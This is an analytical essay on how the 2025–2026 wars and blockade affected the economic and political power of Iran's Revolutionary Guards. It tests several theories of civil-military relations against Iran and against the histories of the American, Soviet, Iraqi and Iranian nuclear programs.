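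Exemptions can reach people outside the regime, as they did Cuba's private landlords, but those people can quickly lose their customers when policy changes. A trader will hesitate to buy a warehouse if his licence may disappear next year. Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026) lists a notice that suspended several American exemptions and licences for Iran on the day Washington launched Operation Economic Outcast. No study seems to have measured whether exemptions reduce insiders' share of trade, so the case for them is mostly theoretical, though they harm ordinary people less than any other measure here.

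### Tighter enforcement

Stricter enforcement reduces insiders' profits if it raises their costs or stops their cargoes. By 11 November, US Central Command claimed that the blockade of Iran had prevented more than $30 billion of crude exports, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The Treasury says the regime has run out of oil at sea beyond the blockade and is trying to recover billions from its own middlemen. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis cited by CBS, however, found that about $1 billion of oil was still getting past the navy.

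The Guards appear to be losing money. JNS's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports the American commander's claim that they are not paying their troops. Ali's *Iran delays salaries for IRGC under weight of US pressure* (2026) reports that a Guards member's family told The Algemeiner that salaries were months late. The commander is fighting the Guards and the second account comes from one family, but the claim is plausible because a government without oil income may be unable to pay the armed forces the cash it guaranteed them.

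Weapons have been harder to stop than oil. The numbered agencies kept importing military goods during the first four months of the war, by land and air as well as sea. Jalilvand adds that the blockade forces more of Iran's trade onto hidden and overland routes, where the Guards' networks matter most.

Ordinary Iranians bear much of the cost. IBTimes UK reports that consumer prices in October were 88.7 per cent higher than a year earlier, and food and drink prices 112.6 per cent higher. President Pezeshkian said total trade had fallen by 25 to 35 per cent, with imports down more than exports.

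## Do foreign attacks and threats strengthen soldiers against civilian leaders?

An army that loses money under a blockade may still gain influence, because a government at war needs its soldiers more. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether this usually happens. Some expect a lasting foreign threat to put soldiers in charge, while others expect it to keep them busy and out of politics.

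### Soldiers in a country that is always in danger

In *The Garrison State*, Lasswell (1941) imagined a world in which "specialists on violence" had replaced businessmen as the most powerful group in society. He reasoned that because bombers put factory workers in as much danger as soldiers, a government would have to organise the whole country for defence and judge every policy by what it adds to fighting strength. Officers would then need a say in production, employment and propaganda, and would learn the skills of managers and publicists.

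He expected elections and parliaments to disappear. Rulers would hold down the production of consumer goods and use war scares to keep the public willing to go without. He also expected incomes to become somewhat more equal, because large differences would damage morale among people who all faced the same bombs.

Lasswell called this a "picture of the probable" and did not test it. He acknowledged that no military state had yet combined lasting army rule with modern technology. The Cold War was later close to a test of it. For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for a war that could have destroyed them both, and each built an enormous arms industry. Generals did not take over either government.

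### Foreign and domestic threats

Desch (1999) argues in *Civilian Control of the Military* that a foreign threat usually makes soldiers easier to control. He measures control by how often civilian leaders get their way when officers want something different. He suspects that compromises are a sign of weak control, because leaders who firmly control their army do not have to bargain with it.

A foreign enemy threatens everyone in the state, so civilian politicians tend to unite, and leaders who understand defence are more likely to reach office. These leaders can leave the fighting to professional soldiers, who have a clear job and usually the money to do it. A domestic threat divides civilians, and rival factions seek support from the army. It may also endanger the army itself. Desch lists what officers want to protect, from least to most important: their share of the budget, their autonomy,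 their cohesion and the survival of their institution.

Combining the two kinds of threat gives four predictions about civilian control:

| | Strong foreign threat | Weak foreign threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strong domestic threat | Poor, with outcomes from civilian to military dominance | Worst |
| Weak domestic threat | Good | Mixed |

When foreign and domestic threats are both strong, officers may want to take power but hold back because a coup could lose the war. Desch's theory does not predict whether they will attempt a coup in this case, so he looks at other causes, especially whether the army's doctrine prepares it to fight foreigners or to police its own people.

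His evidence includes the weakening of civilian control in both Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister joined an attempted coup while the danger from abroad was fading and the Soviet Union was breaking up.

Germany in the First World War, which Desch also examines, is harder for his theory to explain. While the country fought enemies on several fronts, Generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff became powerful enough to force out the chancellor in 1917. Germany also had strikes and severe food shortages by then, so one can class it as facing both external and internal threats, a combination for which the theory makes no clear prediction. But a long war will exhaust almost any country and cause unrest, and if every such case is classed this way, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

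### A general's reasons to stay loyal

An army strong enough to defend a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that a general who seizes power must then fight the enemy himself. They use a model to work out when this will deter a coup.

The ruler gives a general of competence θ an amount m of military resources, so the army's strength is θm. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and the enemy has a strength of T. The army's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Being the ruler is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and death or prison is worth 0. A coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. His expected payoffs are:

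Loyalty: b × θm / (θm + T)

Coup: [θm / (θm + 1)] × [θm / (θm + T)] − c

He therefore stays loyal if the enemy is at least this strong:

T ≥ (θm / c) × [θm / (θm + 1) − (b + c)]

Suppose the army has a strength of 4, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. The general would have an 80 per cent chance of defeating the ruler's guards. Against an enemy of strength 4, he would win the war half the time, so loyalty is worth 0.2 to him and a coup is worth 0.3, and he rebels. Against an enemy of strength 16, he would win only a fifth of the time, so loyalty is worth 0.08 and a coup 0.06, and he stays loyal. Power is worth less to him when the enemy is stronger, because he is less likely to live to enjoy it, but he loses the same amount, c, by staging a coup. With these numbers, he stays loyal against any enemy of strength 12 or more.

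In this model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always choose a military budget that prevents a coup, though that budget may be too small to win the war. Coups happen only when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. If the ruler overestimates the threat, he may build an army large enough to overthrow him, while the general knows that the enemy is weak enough to handle after a coup.

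McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge (2015), who found that coups are less likely in wartime, and another study that found the same for international crises. McMahon and Slantchev's model can explain this, since both the ruler and the general can see in a war how serious the threat is. One simpler explanation is that a coup is hard to plan from the front. Soldiers still sometimes take the risk, as in Mali, where they overthrew the president in 2012 during a rebellion in the north. The state still had to fight the rebels afterwards.

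In the model, the general can only stage a coup or stay loyal. A real general may stay loyal and still demand a say in budgets, appointments and peace talks, so the rarity of coups in wartime does not mean that soldiers have little influence.

### More power for the ruler, or for the officers?

Foreign threats can also weaken parliaments and courts without weakening the ruler's control of the army. Gibler (2010), in *Outside-In*, argues that when another state threatens a country's territory, opposition politicians support the leader, even in countries that are not democracies, and that the leader then uses this support to reduce the number of institutions that can block his policies.

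Foreign threats often enlarge the army as well. In *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, Gibler and Miller (2014) argue that governments respond to territorial threats by recruiting more soldiers, and that the public mostly pays for them willingly because it wants security. Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, link lasting territorial threat to the collapse of democracies. Such a threat gives the executive both more authority and a large land army. In these accounts, leaders and soldiers can both gain at the expense of other civilian institutions.

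Kim (2019), in *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes*, disagrees more directly with Desch. Kim argues that threats to territory encourage officers to intervene in politics as guardians of the nation, and make military regimes run jointly by a group of officers more likely. The effect grows as the threat persists.

These territorial theories may not apply to Iran. The United States and Israel bombed Iran without claiming any of its territory, and people may respond differently to bombing than to a neighbour's claim to their land.

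### Two wars with an uprising between them

On the first day of the June 2025 war, Israel killed the Guards' commander-in-chief, Hossein Salami, the head of their missile force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, and the chief of the armed forces' general staff, Mohammad Bagheri. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei quickly appointed replacements. In August Iran created a Defence Council of commanders and officials, chaired by the president. Khamenei was a cleric and therefore a civilian leader in Desch's sense. He kept the final say over war and diplomacy, so there is little sign that the first war moved power from civilians to soldiers.

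The domestic threat then grew. The rial's collapse after the war set off the protests of late December and early January, according to *Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard controls a sprawling business empire* (Ma 2026). The regime killed thousands of people with the Guards' help. The Guards exist to protect the Islamic Republic, so any movement to overthrow it also threatens their survival, which Desch expects officers to care about most.

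Desch treats foreign and domestic threats as separate causes, but in Iran the foreign threat contributed to the domestic one. Sanctions and bombing damaged an economy already suffering from drought, power cuts and mismanagement, and people who had lost their savings protested. Attacking a hostile regime may therefore create both a foreign threat, which should strengthen civilian control under Desch's theory, and a domestic one.

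The second war began on 28 February 2026 with the strikes that killed Khamenei. President Trump offered members of the Guards immunity if they laid down their arms. Such an offer would make disloyalty more attractive in McMahon and Slantchev's model. Ma describes how the Guards instead fired missiles at commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

The Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints the supreme leader, chose Ali Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026) says many people regarded him as close to the Guards. They therefore had a reason to want him, but the article does not show that commanders pressed the clerics to choose him. The Guards would probably have influenced the succession in peacetime too, since a successor to Ali Khamenei, who was 86, would have needed their support.

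### Who decides in Tehran?

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since his appointment. Iranian officials say he is alive, in charge and staying hidden for his safety. On 26 November he issued a written message urging the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, to expand its reach across Iranian society. The message is weak evidence that he is governing, because someone else could have written it.

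Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* reports that six members of the Supreme National Security Council, which has 13 in all, now dominate decisions. President Masoud Pezeshkian told CBS that a team of six reaches decisions through coordination. Besides Pezeshkian, its members are thought to be:

- Ahmad Vahidi, commander-in-chief of the Guards
- Ali Abdollahi, chief of the armed forces' general staff
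- Mohsen Rezaei, the council's secretary and a former head of the Guards
- Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former Guards brigadier general
- Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister

Two of the six are serving commanders, and two more once held senior posts in the Guards. Former officers do not always side with serving ones. Ghalibaf, for example, negotiated the June deal with Washington, which some of the Guards opposed.

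The German scholar of Islam Reinhard Schulze gives a different list, which he presents as an assessment of informal power, according to Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026). It omits the president and foreign minister and adds the head of the judiciary and Hossein Taeb, a former intelligence chief. Schulze describes a power cartel whose members cooperate but may have different interests, and he says the civilian government answers for the economic crisis. If Schulze is right, Iran's elected president, Pezeshkian, has much less influence than his own account implies. Pezeshkian has an obvious reason to present himself as a decision-maker.

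Other observers think the Guards are closer to full control. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, reports that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures think the Guards may dominate key decisions. In Atlantico's *L'Iran fonctionne désormais sans son guide suprême et voilà qui gouverne réellement* (2026), the journalist Emmanuel Razavi says that the army and the clerics are subordinate to the Guards, and that the Guards' factions unite whenever the regime's survival is at stake. The same article reports unconfirmed claims from inside the regime that Mojtaba may be in a coma.

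The clerics around the supreme leader have most clearly lost power. His office used to approve appointments to ministries, the courts and the state broadcaster, but the executive now has more freedom, according to the Hindustan Times article. For the first time in decades, the intelligence minister is not a cleric. Some civilian officials have therefore gained freedom from the leader's office, along with the generals.

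The biggest decisions, including those on nuclear policy and on ending or resuming the war, reportedly need the consent of all six men. If this account is accurate, the generals can block the president on these decisions, so civilian control is not firm by Desch's standard, but he can also block them.

The war also removed politicians who might have balanced the Guards. Jalilvand writes that the deaths of political leaders, including Khamenei and Ali Larijani, strengthened the Guards' position. Larijani was the security council's secretary when the war began, and Rezaei now holds that post. The evidence suggests that the Guards gained political power in 2026, mostly from the clerics, but the balance of power between the Guards and the elected government remains uncertain.

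### What the wars did to the Guards' income

In June 2026 Jalilvand described three ways in which the war could enlarge the Guards' economic power. Only one was already under way.

| Source of income | Status in June 2026 | Evidence by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction contracts | Forecast | Fighting had resumed in July, and there was no peace settlement to pay for large-scale rebuilding |
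| Trade through hidden and overland routes | Under way | Military imports had continued, but the blockade had stopped most oil exports |
| Fees for passing through the Strait of Hormuz | Attempted, with an uncertain outcome | The US Navy was escorting tankers through the strait |

Preliminary assessments put the war damage in Iran at up to several hundred billion dollars, and some projections exceed half of the country's prewar annual GDP. The Guards entered construction after 1988 because President Rafsanjani invited them. Jalilvand argues that they no longer need an invitation, since they have the political power to steer rebuilding contracts to their own companies. He expects private firms to do much of the work as subcontractors while the Guards keep most of the profit.

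A government without oil income could award Khatam al-Anbiya a contract to rebuild a refinery and still be unable to buy the steel. The bombing also hit energy, industry and transport, where the Guards have large holdings, so they will have lost property. Profits from rebuilding might not cover that loss.

The move to hidden trade routes probably raised the Guards' share of Iran's trade, but total trade shrank. If Pezeshkian's estimate of a 25 to 35 per cent fall is right, the Guards' share would have to rise by between a third and a half for them to handle the same volume as before. They might still earn more by charging higher fees, since traders with no other route will pay them, but longer routes and bribes also cost more.

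Fees on ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz could have been the Guards' largest windfall. In early May Iran set up a Persian Gulf Strait Authority to collect them, which Jalilvand describes as largely an administrative front for the Guards. The highest estimates of the revenue are in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil passed through the strait each day, or 7.3 billion a year, so raising $30 billion from oil alone would take a fee of about $4 a barrel. Shipowners would pay that only if forced to, and Iran would struggle to force them while the US Navy is escorting tankers.

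The losses are better documented than these gains, although much of the evidence comes from Iran's enemies. US Central Command claimed that the blockade had prevented more than $30 billion of crude exports by November, about two-thirds of OPEC's figure for Iran's oil revenue in 2024. If the Guards would have sold half of that oil, the share Reuters reported for 2024, they lost control of about $15 billion in sales. Their own loss would be smaller, because they passed much of the money on.

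Inflation also hurt some members of the Guards more than others. Consumer prices were 88.7 per cent higher in October than a year earlier, so a soldier whose pay had not risen could buy only 53 per cent as much with it, even if it arrived on time. An officer with dollars in Dubai would have been largely protected.

Seven weeks after the first blockade began, Jalilvand concluded that the war had not strategically weakened the Guards, either politically or economically. The second blockade and the reports of unpaid troops came later, and they weaken his economic conclusion more than his political one. On the evidence to 1 December, the Guards as an organisation probably lost income but may have gained relative to private firms and civilian ministries.

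### How well the theories fit Iran

Lasswell's picture of officers who run factories and sell goods fits the Guards well. But the Guards acquired most of their businesses through peacetime patronage and privatisation, when the danger from abroad was lower than in 2026. Iran also differs from Lasswell's picture in still having a parliament and an elected president. He expected shared danger to make incomes more equal, but inequality grew after 2012.

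If we count both the foreign and domestic threats as strong, Desch's theory predicts poor civilian control, and the reported arrangement of six men looks like that. This is only weak confirmation, because the theory allows almost any outcome in this situation. Desch also predicts more specifically that a threat from society to both the army and the civilian government can produce a civilian dictatorship with military support, and he cites Alberto Fujimori's Peru. Iran faced that kind of threat in January 2026, and the Guards defended the civilian regime, although they had often done so before.

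Gibler's theory fits Iran less well. A successful rally around the leader should have left fewer people able to block decisions. Instead, opponents held mass protests six months after the first war, and a group whose members must agree replaced the one person who had made final decisions. Shared rule by men with military backgrounds is closer to what Kim expects, but two of the group's six members are civilians and no officer formally heads the state.

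No coup took place, which is consistent with McMahon and Slantchev, but coups are rare and one country adds little evidence. In their model, a domestic uprising is also an outside threat that can keep a general loyal, whereas Desch expects domestic threats to weaken civilian control. In January the Guards fought the protesters and left Khamenei in power, which fits McMahon and Slantchev's view.

None of these theories covers a case in which an enemy kills the ruler. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who wants power must spend resources on a coup that may fail. In Iran, the United States and Israel killed Khamenei, who had controlled the Guards for almost 37 years, and his successor has been unable or unwilling to appear in public. The Guards' influence seems to have grown much more after his death than after the 2025 war, which killed commanders but left the supreme leader in place.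 The protests came between the two wars, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to Khamenei's death.

Events after the fighting could better distinguish between the theories. If the foreign threat faded while Iranians kept protesting, Desch would expect civilian control to weaken further. Lasswell's argument implies that soldiers would find it harder to justify their power without that threat.

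## Who took control of nuclear programs that came under foreign threat?

Soldiers' influence over a whole government is hard to observe. Finding out who ran a single program is often easier, because decrees, budgets and appointments show when someone new took charge. Nuclear programs are a useful test because several have operated under serious foreign threat and left good records.

### Five steps of control

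A security institution's control over a program can go as far as any of five steps.

| Step | What the security institution does | What others still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Protects the sites and the most important staff | Who works there and on what |
| Vetting | Decides who may work on the program and whom they may talk to | What the staff work on |
| Being the main customer | Pays for or receives most of the product, and so shapes what the program makes | Who manages the work and how |
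| Directing | Sets the goals, appoints managers and divides the budget | Who formally holds the plants and staff |
| Owning | Holds the plants, staff and budget as its own | Very little, short of the ruler taking the program away |

An institution can take part in some steps of a nuclear program and not others. For example, civilians may design a bomb that only the air force would use, in a laboratory guarded by police.

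A foreign threat can be an enemy building a weapon that endangers the country, or an enemy attacking the country's own nuclear program. The United States and the Soviet Union faced mainly the first kind in the 1940s, while Iraq and Iran have faced both.

### The United States, 1942–47

Civilians ran the first American work on uranium. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee led by the head of the National Bureau of Standards in 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him by letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb. From 1941 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran the work and gave research contracts to universities.

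In June 1942 Roosevelt approved Bush's plan for the Army to build the production plants. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Army's new Manhattan District in September, and by May 1943 the District had taken over the research contracts too. The Army owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, hired companies to run them, guarded them and investigated their workers. It had gone through all five steps in about a year. A small committee under Bush still supervised Groves, however.

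Bush himself had asked the Army for help, so it did not seize the program from the scientists. He needed an organisation that could build factories, obtain scarce steel and hide the cost. The project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak, far more than an agency that mostly hired professors could manage.

The program was rushed for fear of a German bomb, and this made it larger. The Army built several kinds of plant at once because nobody had time to find out which worked best. A government that wanted a bomb in peacetime would still have needed large factories and secrecy.

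Civilians kept some control even inside the Army's program. Groves planned to commission the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory as officers, but the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected. The laboratory opened with a civilian staff, under a contract with the University of California.

The Army kept control of the American nuclear program after the German threat disappeared. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The Army ran the program for two more years, through the defeat of Germany and the bombing of Japan.

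Congress then had to decide who should run the nuclear program in peacetime. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers lead the new atomic agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission.

In February 1946, during the debate over McMahon's bill, the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with evidence of Soviet spying on the atomic project. Senators then tightened the bill's secrecy rules, and the final version allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. They also added a Military Liaison Committee, whose objections to the commission's decisions could go up to the president.

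President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants, the uranium and the bombs on 1 January 1947. The armed forces became the commission's main customer and had a formal right to object to its decisions. Background checks passed from the Army to another security institution, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

The new Soviet threat led to more secrecy and a larger military role than McMahon had proposed, but it did not stop the return to civilian control. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs and Truman refused.

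### The Soviet Union, 1945–53

The Soviet program also began with civilian scientists. In September 1942 the State Defense Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, told the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon led the work. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, supplied intelligence about the American and British project. The Wilson Center's document collection *Pervukhin, Mikhail* includes a September 1944 letter in which Kurchatov, like Bush, turned to a more powerful institution for help. He complained to Beria that the work was going badly and hoped Beria would speed it up.

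Beria received much wider powers after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. PBS and the Nuclear Museum date his appointment to 7 August, and the Soviet State Defense Committee issued the formal decree on 20 August. The decree created a Special Committee, chaired by Beria, with authority over all work on atomic energy, from looking for uranium in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia to building the bomb.

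The committee had its own staff and its own account at the State Bank. A new body, the First Main Directorate, ran the laboratories and factories, and no other organisation could ask for information about them without special permission. Beria also supervised all foreign intelligence on the bomb, including that gathered by the army's spies.

The decree put the program's First Main Directorate under the central government rather than the secret police. Its director, Boris Vannikov, had run the munitions industry. Of the committee's nine members, only Beria and his deputy Avraami Zavenyagin came from the secret police. The others were physicists, industrial managers, planners and a senior party official. None held a command in the armed forces, although only the armed forces would use the bomb.

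The secret police guarded the Soviet program's sites and vetted its staff, and their prisoners built many of the plants. Beria directed the program personally. He gave up the police ministry at the end of 1945 but remained a deputy head of government and stayed in charge of the Special Committee. For most of the period, other men ran the police while he directed the program, though he had allies in the security services.

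At least one scientist resisted. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the committee, asked to resign and complained to Stalin that Beria did not understand the science. Stalin let him leave the committee in December 1945 and removed him from his own institute the next year.

Hiroshima made the Soviet program urgent, but it does not explain why Stalin chose Beria to run it. In 1946 the United States also feared a rival's bomb, yet it put its program under civilian control. Stalin already relied on Beria for spying, prison labour and much of the wartime arms industry. According to PBS, a colleague recalled that an order from Beria was a matter of life and death.

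Beria lost the program because of a struggle among Stalin's successors. Stalin died in March 1953, and on 26 June the other leaders arrested Beria, abolished the Special Committee and gave its work to a new ministry, called Medium Machine Building to disguise its purpose. Its first minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, was an industrial manager. The American threat had not eased, since the United States had tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952.

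The program did not fully break with the secret police. Security services still guarded the sites and checked the staff, and Zavenyagin became minister in 1955.

### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it began operating. The reactor belonged to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body. Saddam Hussein had been the commission's president from 1973 to 1979, so it already answered to Iraq's ruler, but not to the military.

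In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses new Iraqi sources to conclude that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq had worked towards a weapon before the strike, but she calls that effort "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by iranians.global).

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter takes the earlier effort more seriously, treating the reactor as part of Saddam's attempt to get a bomb. But he doubts it could have produced much plutonium, because French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed. He agrees that Saddam's commitment seems to have grown after the attack. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom the regime had imprisoned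 in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition.

The program became secret quickly but moved to military industry much later. The dates come from ISG's *Nuclear*, part of the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion:

- In January 1982 the commission set up an office to enrich uranium.
- In April 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a head of military industry, began a study of what a weapons program would need.
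- In August 1987 one of the enrichment groups left the commission and began to report to him.
- In November 1987 his weapons team moved the other way, into the commission.
- In November 1988 the commission's weapons and enrichment groups moved to his new ministry, and in January 1989 they took the cover name Petrochemical Project 3.

Iraq's military industry, headed by Hussein Kamel, directed and owned the nuclear weapons program from early 1989. Kamel had also supervised Saddam's most trusted security service, so the transfer brought the program closer to the secret police.

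The strike came more than seven years before the nuclear work was transferred, so it is a weak direct explanation for the move. Iraq had fought Iran for most of that time and had greatly expanded its arms factories. *The Organizational Structure of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes*, by the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, describes all of Iraq's banned weapons programs as integral parts of its military industries. The nuclear work joined an organisation already responsible for other weapons.

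The strike may still have indirectly helped Kamel take over the program. After losing the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, and in late 1987 it began building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Kamel's organisation had engineers, workshops and foreign suppliers that a research commission lacked. The Army's role in the United States program had grown for a similar reason. But Iraq would have needed some of the same workshops for a plutonium bomb, so Kamel might have taken over even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

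### Did Iraq's program grow from 400 people to 7,000?

Writers who argue that the strike backfired often say that Iraq's program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza gave these numbers from memory in CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003). Reiter repeats them, citing the interview and a memoir by Jafar.

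Hamza is a disputed witness. Reiter records in his notes that Hussein Kamel called Hamza a "professional liar" and that the former weapons inspector David Albright came to think Hamza had exaggerated his experiences. Other sources support the larger staff figure better than the smaller one.

| Source | Group counted | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Hamza, on CNN | Scientists and technologists running the program in 1981 | 400 |
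| ISG | The enrichment office set up in 1982 | Several hundred at most |
| Federation of American Scientists | The whole commission before it lost the weapons project | About 2,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | The commission and the weapons project together in 1991 | About 7,000 |
| ISG | The nuclear program when it ended in early 1991 | Several thousand |

The workforce grew three and a half times by the two counts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)*, and more than seventeen times by Hamza's numbers. The Federation's counts offer a fairer comparison because both include the commission's ordinary staff. Its smaller count is undated and may come from years after the 1981 strike, so the workforce could have grown more than three and a half times since 1981.

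The American weapons inspector David Kay told the Senate in 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved in Iraq's nuclear program, according to Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The CIA said in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, exportcontrols.info reports. These estimates may share sources, and counting technicians gives a much larger total than counting only physicists.

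The money figures, neither of which is a yearly budget, are even harder to compare. Hamza said that Iraq had invested $400 million by the time of the strike, mainly in the French reactor and related Italian plants. The $10 billion went into the secret program that followed. Investigators first valued that program at about $5 billion and later at double that, according to the Middle East Policy Council.

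Iraq spent much more on its nuclear program in the ten years after the strike than it had before, but much of the growth seems to have come late. ISG finds that Iraq took serious steps to build nuclear infrastructure only near the end of the war with Iran, so the strike cannot explain all of the growth.

American-led forces bombed most of Iraq's main nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, and Saddam ended the program that year. But many of the scientists stayed in military industry. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the regime began moving them to related jobs there around 1992 to preserve their skills, and stopped them from quitting or leaving the country.

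### Iran from Stuxnet to the 2022 guard command

Two institutions have shared Iran's nuclear work. The Atomic Energy Organization, a civilian body whose head is a vice-president, enriches uranium and runs the reactors. The defence ministry ran research on weapons under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a Revolutionary Guards officer, until Tehran halted the effort in 2003, according to American intelligence. The armed forces therefore already directed the weapons research before the main campaign of sabotage began.

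Stuxnet was malicious software that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written. It made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before security researchers discovered it in 2010.

The Guards' cyber forces grew over the next few years. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on US banks between 2011 and 2013, alleging that they worked for companies acting for the Guards and other parts of the state.

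Stuxnet gave Tehran a reason to spend more on cyber forces, but the mass protests over the 2009 presidential election, which Iranians organised partly online, had already given it one. A consortium linked to the Guards bought control of the national telecommunications company in September 2009, before anyone had identified Stuxnet. A larger cyber force also does not amount to any of the five steps, because a hacker who attacks an American bank has no authority over a centrifuge plant.

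Assassinations affected the program more directly. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four people whom Iran described as nuclear scientists. The government gave other scientists bodyguards. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist with reported ties to the Guards, survived a bombing in November 2010 and became head of the Atomic Energy Organization three months later. So even a civilian institution could have a leader whom the Guards trusted.

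In November 2020, assassins killed Fakhrizadeh despite his bodyguards. Parliament quickly passed a law ordering more enrichment, over the objections of President Rouhani's government. The killing helped move a decision about the program away from the president, but the hardliners who gained were members of parliament.

There is clearer evidence that the Guards' role at nuclear sites grew in 2022, after sabotage at Natanz and elsewhere. Early that year, an Iranian general announced a planned command to protect nuclear sites, according to Shafaq News' *IRGC forms a new nuclear command center* (2022). State media officially confirmed that the command existed on 14 March, when they reported that the Guards had arrested a team planning to sabotage the Fordow enrichment plant. Iran Watch (2022), summarising a Reuters report, says that Iranian media accused Israeli intelligence of recruiting the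 team.

Kleiman (2022), in *Iran forms special security unit to protect nuclear scientists, facilities*, reported that Iran's new nuclear security command would come under the Guards' intelligence service and protect important people as well as buildings. This guarding role probably also gave the Guards more say in vetting staff, because a service looking for saboteurs needs to check the people who work there.

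Atalayar's opinion article *Nuclear Corps Command is a step towards further secrecy* argues that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei created the command to end a long rivalry between the Guards and the civilian intelligence ministry. If so, the Guards gained partly at the expense of other security officials. The article offers little evidence for this claim, and the Guards may already have been protecting some of the sites. Fordow stands on a former Guards base.

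Even so, the 2022 command is the most direct evidence in these four cases that attacks on a program gave a security institution a larger role in it. It came soon after a series of attacks, and its stated purpose was to prevent more. But there is no sign that it could decide how much uranium Iran enriched.

### Who has directed Iran's program since the 2025 strikes?

Bombing in June 2025 damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, and Israel killed at least a dozen nuclear scientists. In early July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency and required the Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. The Atomic Energy Organization thus lost some of its authority to a council that includes commanders and civilians.

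The organisation still speaks for the program. In August 2026 its head, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until there was an approved wartime procedure, as Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports. Eslami is a civilian who spent much of his career in the defence industry. His statement does not show who made the decision.

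Iran's Revolutionary Guards appear to have gained influence over nuclear diplomacy. i24NEWS's *IRGC consolidates decision-making power while new supreme leader takes back seat*, relaying a Reuters account from spring 2026, reports that their growing power was already affecting talks with Washington. Iran had proposed leaving the nuclear issue until the war was over, while the Americans wanted to discuss it first.

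The war gave commanders more say in every major decision in Tehran, so their greater influence over nuclear policy does not show that anything specific to the nuclear program caused the change. The president and the foreign minister reportedly still have to agree to nuclear policy.

There is no public evidence that the Guards have taken ownership of the enrichment plants. But before the 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Without inspections, outsiders cannot confirm who now controls that stockpile. A secret effort to build a weapon would probably belong to the Guards or the defence ministry, as the earlier one did.

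### Why four bomb programs are a poor test

All four programs were building a bomb or came close to building one. Because armed forces would normally be the ones to use a bomb, soldiers would have had some control over the programs even without a foreign threat.

Even four clear takeovers by security institutions would be weak evidence that foreign threats cause them, and Iran's is not a clear case. Suppose these institutions end up directing 80 per cent of weapons programs in safe countries and 90 per cent in threatened ones. They would then end up directing four out of four threatened programs about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), compared with 41 per cent if threats had no effect (0.8⁴).

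Civilians can keep control of a nuclear program under foreign threat, as they did in India. India lost a border war to China in 1962, China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and India fought Pakistan in 1965 and 1971. Yet India's civilian atomic scientists developed the device it tested in 1974, and the army did little more than prepare the test site. Indian leaders had long kept soldiers out of major decisions and continued to do so despite these threats.

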